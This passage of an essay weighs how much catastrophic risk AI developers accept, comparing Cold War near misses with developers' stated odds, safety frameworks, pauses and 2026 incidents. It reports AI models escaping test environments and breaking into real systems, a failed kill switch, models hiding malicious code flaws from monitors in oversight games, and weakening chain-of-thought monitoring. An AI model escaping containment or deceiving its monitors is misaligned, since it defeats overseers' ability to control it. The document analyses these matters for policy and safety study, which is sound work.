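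People who run dangerous projects also learn from survival, but they often learn the wrong lesson. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, published experiments on this in 2008. In one, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft who, short of time, had skipped a review and failed to investigate a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but there were three different endings: the mission went smoothly, the flaw caused trouble and the mission succeeded only because the Sun happened to be in the right place, or the spacecraft was lost.

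The participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth success. They judged him more harshly when exactly the same choices ended in failure.

In another experiment, participants decided each day whether to drive a rover across Mars. One day the forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm, and such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Some participants had heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of them drove on, compared with 13 percent of those who had heard nothing about earlier storms.

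Both groups said that the risk was 40 percent, but the first group, who knew of the earlier escapes, were more willing to take it. The near misses had raised their risk tolerance without changing their estimate of the risk. It would have been reasonable for them to doubt the forecast. A rover with a 40 percent chance of breaking down in each storm would get through three storms only about 22 percent of the time, so a few escapes are some evidence that the true risk is lower.

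NASA's own history suggests that this happens outside the laboratory. Foam broke off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank and hit the craft on many flights, and managers gradually came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia*, and all seven astronauts died.

In 2012 Tinsley and Dillon, with Matthew Cronin, reported that the effect of a near miss depends on how people think of it. People took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that *did not* happen, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that *almost* happened. Tertrais describes the nuclear incidents in something like the first way, and Lewis and colleagues describe them in the second. Even if Tertrais is right about the history, his readers might become more careless than the facts justify.

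Cold War officials reacted in both ways. The Strategic Air Command kept flying armed bombers for seven years after the crash at Goldsboro, and stopped only after two more serious crashes. President Reagan seems to have taken the 1983 scare as a warning. A double agent in Soviet intelligence had told the British how frightened Soviet leaders were, and a former chief historian of the CIA believes this convinced Reagan that the fear was genuine. Reagan later wrote that in his first years in office he had assumed the Russians considered an American first strike unthinkable, and had slowly realized that many of them did not.

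## What AI developers say and do about civilization-scale risk

AI developers publish much of what they believe about the risks they are taking, whereas historians waited decades for the archives that show what Cold War leaders believed about theirs. By December 2026, several leaders of AI companies had given a probability of catastrophe, more than a thousand employees had signed a joint statement, and two companies had held back the training of their strongest models.

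This evidence is about AI developers themselves, so it doesn't depend on the shaky inference from presidents and generals to companies. Its weakness is that much of it requires little sacrifice. Anyone can state a probability, and a company can rewrite its own rules. Giving up time or money is harder to fake, so actions that involve such a sacrifice deserve the most weight.

### The odds that leaders have named

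In October 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an interviewer that there was a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. His estimate combined the risks of AI systems misbehaving, people or countries misusing them, conflict over them, and societies failing to cope. Two years later he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, without defining that phrase further.

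Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in March 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of ending humanity, but that he thought the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. This is probably the closest any head of a leading AI company has come to saying outright that he accepts a risk of extinction.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" but has avoided giving odds. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also declined to give a number in 2025, though he called the risk non-zero and probably not negligible. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

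| Who | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | June 2011 | Human extinction within about a year of human-level AI | Maybe 5%, maybe 50% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go very badly | 25% |
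| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |

Amodei's 25 percent is about 80,000 times Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, but Compton's limit was for the risk his own project would add, while Amodei's figure covers everything anyone might do with AI. Most of that risk would presumably remain if Anthropic closed tomorrow. To work out a developer's risk tolerance, we would need to know how much risk he thinks his own company adds or removes, and none of the people in the table gave a figure for that.

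In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the picture of AI developers rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He thinks the odds depend on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". So his 25 percent is presumably in part a forecast of how badly people will choose. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, Amodei is taking a bigger risk than he believes, and we can't infer from the true odds how much risk he is willing to accept.

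Hubinger's figure is harder to explain as advertising, although a frightening forecast can promote a product by implying that it is powerful. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he gave his figure in support of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who was leaving Anthropic in protest and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but he wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

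### Pachocki's warning

OpenAI's chief scientist gave no number either, but he made a more specific admission. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* on September 6 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". That phrase leaves open the possibility that full speed was still responsible when he wrote, and he did not say when it would stop being so.

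He worries most that developers are becoming less able to tell what their models are doing. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company's own tests indicate that this method is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. If that continues, the people deciding whether to go ahead with each new model will know less about the risk than they did with the last one.

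Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defense. AI systems are getting very good at breaking into computers, and he expects that only capable, well-aligned AI will be able to stop other people's dangerous AI. He says OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he stresses that he doesn't think greatly speeding up research is the right choice for researchers as a group, so the situation he describes is a prisoner's dilemma.

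He calls the idea of racing ahead at all costs absurd, and promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed". The statement closest to "Better dead than Red" that week came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. He also said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", which, taken literally, would justify almost any risk.

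### Pacing the Frontier

Pachocki and Amodei had both signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, the short statement on which Zhao left his comment about the Manhattan Project. The signers wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting systems might become too capable for anyone to understand or control. They argued that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

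On the day of publication, akrolsmir counted 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The statement's site later listed 1,386 signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reports a rough estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by then, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google. He also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Rohin Shah, who now works at Google, also signed. His optimism in 2019 had rested partly on developers' fear for their own lives.

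The signers did not ask any company to slow down. They also did not propose a speed limit, say what would justify one, or mention extinction. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports the statement, thinks it had to be this vague to get so many signatures. Nate Soares was more critical. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once.

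The signatures are fairly good evidence of what the signers believe, but weak evidence of what they would give up for safety, because signing required little of them. Many Cold War officials went ahead because they hadn't heard of a danger or didn't believe in it, but the leaders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI can no longer use that excuse.

The signers' comments suggest they keep working on AI for different reasons. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde works at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of data. He wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Coxon signed in July and resigned about six weeks later.

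### What the safety frameworks allow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. These rules should be better evidence than opinions, because outsiders can catch a company breaking them.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version separates Anthropic's own commitments, which apply whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to publishing regular reports on its models' risks, setting itself public safety goals and keeping up with its competitors' safety efforts. It promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

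Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors advanced rapidly would help nobody. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It had hoped its policy would encourage governments to make similar rules binding on everyone, but they mostly had not.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. If a model's capabilities are "High", the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If they are "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has worked out what those should be. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 might have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

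The framework also lets OpenAI loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something stricter. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, the sort of detailed argument from evidence that regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration.

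The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists capability levels that would be dangerous without extra protection. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews whether it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company warns that some of the protections do little good unless everyone adopts them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

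None of the three companies says what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Carl Walske's 1968 standards for nuclear weapons set a limit on the probability of a much smaller disaster. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But this puts a large industrial disaster in the same class as human extinction, and OpenAI sets no maximum probability for either.

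All three companies also leave themselves room to do less if a rival does less. Each can defend its own clause, but together the clauses could lower standards. If one developer cuts a safeguard, a second may follow, and the first can then cite the second's cut to justify another. How much risk a company's written policy tolerates therefore depends partly on how its least careful competitor behaves, as Rendall and colleagues feared for rival states.

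### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that developers calculate the risk instead of describing it. They defined the Compton constant as the probability that a race to AGI ends with humanity losing control of the Earth.

Their calculation assumes that developers will use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger, untrusted ones. To estimate how well this might work, the researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it. In one game, a model hides a malicious flaw in a computer program and another has to find it. They then used Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, to describe how each side's success changes with its general ability. A player rated 400 points above another is favored to win by 10 to 1.

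The supervision can also go in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and if the stronger model passes, it checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks, and if one check misses a problem, the later ones can't be trusted.

Suppose catching a deception is easier than carrying one out, by the equivalent of 400 points. If developers use a system they trust to supervise one that is 400 points stronger in a single step, the two advantages cancel and the chance of success is 50 percent. With two steps of 200 points, each check succeeds about 76 percent of the time, and both succeed about 58 percent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all four succeed is about 52 percent, so two steps work best in this example.

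Engels and colleagues measured how often supervision succeeds in four games when the supervised system is 400 Elo points stronger than its supervisor. With the best number of supervision steps for each game, it succeeded 52 percent of the time in a debate, but only 9 to 14 percent in the other three games. Success rates were lower still for stronger systems. Tegmark concluded that the Compton constant, the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI, is above 90 percent.

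That conclusion needs several more assumptions. The stronger system must be trying to escape, developers must have no other effective safeguard, and a single failure must be impossible to correct. The pattern in these games must also hold for real supervision of systems far more capable than any that Engels and colleagues tested. A developer could reasonably dispute all of these assumptions. Because this estimate is already so high, doubts about it mostly lower the estimated risk, whereas doubts about the ignition calculation could only raise it.

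The proposal is useful even if the first estimate is poor. If a company published a risk estimate of, say, 5 percent and went ahead, everyone would know it was willing to accept a risk that high. That may be one reason the leading companies have preferred words like "low" and "acceptable" rather than numbers.

### OpenAI stops for eleven days

In several tests during 2026, models from more than one company escaped their test environments and got into real outside systems. The harm was local, and the companies mostly had not meant to take the risk. These incidents are therefore no better evidence about tolerance for a global catastrophe than the Palomares crash was, but the companies' responses to them are more informative.

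In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that the Hugging Face break-in hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But he thinks that a group of AI agents with the same goals and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. He wants every company to behave as if the incident had happened to it. In Tinsley and Dillon's terms, he describes the break-in as a disaster that almost happened.

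OpenAI paused part of its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On September 20, another of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the company's monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the training run for good and said it might pause again.

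OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Losing eleven days of training is a real setback in a race this close, but it may have been smaller than it seems. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running. The company was also short of computing power that month, and the pause may have freed some of the machines it needed. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it couldn't serve them all.

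The pause also followed a breach, much as the end of the airborne alert followed the Thule crash. A company would probably pause to fix a security weakness whatever it thought about extinction. Altman's suggestion at a staff meeting that September is more relevant, because he talked about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. No joint pause had taken place by early December.

### Anthropic waits six weeks

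On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

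This is probably the best evidence so far of a leading developer making a sacrifice for safety before anything had gone wrong. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Others were less impressed. Lifland and his colleagues modeled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, so its progress does not stop entirely. A reader on the forum LessWrong wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic was using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably expose it.

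Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop better ones. It is concerned about a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the same model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, less than the extra year or two he had hoped for in his September essay.

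The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day promise, he judged that Amodei was offering to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Amodei and his critics may both be right, because they are measuring different things. A delay can use up much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI. We need to judge how much safer the world is by the delay's effect on that timing, and how much risk Anthropic would tolerate by what the company believed it was giving up.

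That cost is hard to estimate. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not think the delay would do much damage, though Anthropic couldn't have counted on that reaction. It had also paused launches of new models, which probably costs more in lost sales.

Even a fairly reckless developer might accept a short delay. On the earlier scale, where disaster is worth 0 and success is worth 1, suppose that waiting six weeks reduces the value of success by 1 percent and lowers a company's risk of disaster from 10 percent to 9. Going ahead at once is worth 0.90, and waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.91, or 0.9009. The company would wait and then knowingly run a 9 percent risk. So a short delay is evidence against indifference to safety, but it is weak evidence of how large a remaining risk the company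 would accept.

### Whether the risk was as low as Anthropic thought

A developer knowingly accepts a risk only if it has a reasonable idea how large the risk is. In one of the reports its new policy requires, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of that argument in October.

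METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

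If METR is right, Anthropic was not taking a large risk in July 2026. But the risk was low because the models' abilities were limited, and Anthropic and its rivals are working to make them more capable. Unless alignment and monitoring improve at least as fast as those abilities, the risk will grow with each generation, and the company may not be able to tell by how much. NASA's managers were in a similar position before *Challenger*, and we can learn more from their mistake about their methods than about their courage.

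### Accepting the risk or trying to lower it

Developers who warn of a large risk but keep building AI may accept the risk because they want what AI will bring or want to be the ones who build it. Or they may think that stopping alone would increase the risk by leaving the work to less careful people.

Musk's remark in 2024 fits the first explanation. Anthropic has always offered the second. In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because the recipe for powerful AI is simple and authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, but in November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits will be great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on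 a rival, so he would apparently accept some risk even if nobody else were working on AI.

Roger Dearnaley gave numbers for the other motive in the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In his example, Amodei thinks there is an 80 percent chance of things going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent if someone else does. By those estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. This agrees with the break-even calculation for a developer who doesn't care who wins.

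But the result depends on how the rival reacts. If Anthropic and its rival are equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 30 percent, halfway between 20 and 40. If Anthropic drops out, the risk rises to 40 percent. But if competition from Anthropic makes both companies hurry, adding 15 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk with Anthropic in the race becomes 45 percent, and the world would be safer if it left. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to draw other companies into a competition over safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", but Mowshowitz thinks it also draws them into a race to superintelligence.

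A developer's belief that it is the careful one is also suspicious, because it gives the developer a convenient reason to keep going. If three developers all believe this, at least two are wrong. They can be sincere and still run a risk that none would accept if it judged itself as it judges the others.

Both explanations predict that developers will carry on while their rivals do, so we can't tell which is correct by watching them carry on. We would learn more if an agreement bound their rivals to slow down. A developer who continues only out of fear of what rivals would do should then slow down sharply too. One who wants the prize for its own sake should look for reasons to refuse the agreement, or sign it and then bargain to keep it weak.

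Some early evidence of this kind comes from Amodei, who is asking for a law that would bind his own company, as the fear explanation predicts. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A company in the lead may like rules that keep every company in its current position, so his support would be more convincing if Anthropic were behind. The evidence about OpenAI is mixed. Altman has told White House officials that the industry needs to pace AI as it becomes more capable, but the New York politician Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

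How a company uses a lead is also evidence of its motives. If it fears only that someone less careful will get there first, it can spend nearly all of its lead on safety. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A full stop of six weeks would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that, and Anthropic's delay was much less than a full stop. If a developer kept a year's lead and still ran a risk that it put at 10 percent, it could hardly blame its rivals for that decision.

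Finally, a developer could say in advance what would make it stop even if nobody else did. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That is a real commitment, but only Anthropic can judge when the condition has been met, and it would not be met if Anthropic thought safe AI was possible but unlikely. A published limit, such as a 5 percent risk from the developer's next model as estimated by outsiders, would be much harder to reinterpret under pressure. No leading developer had published such a limit by early December 2026.
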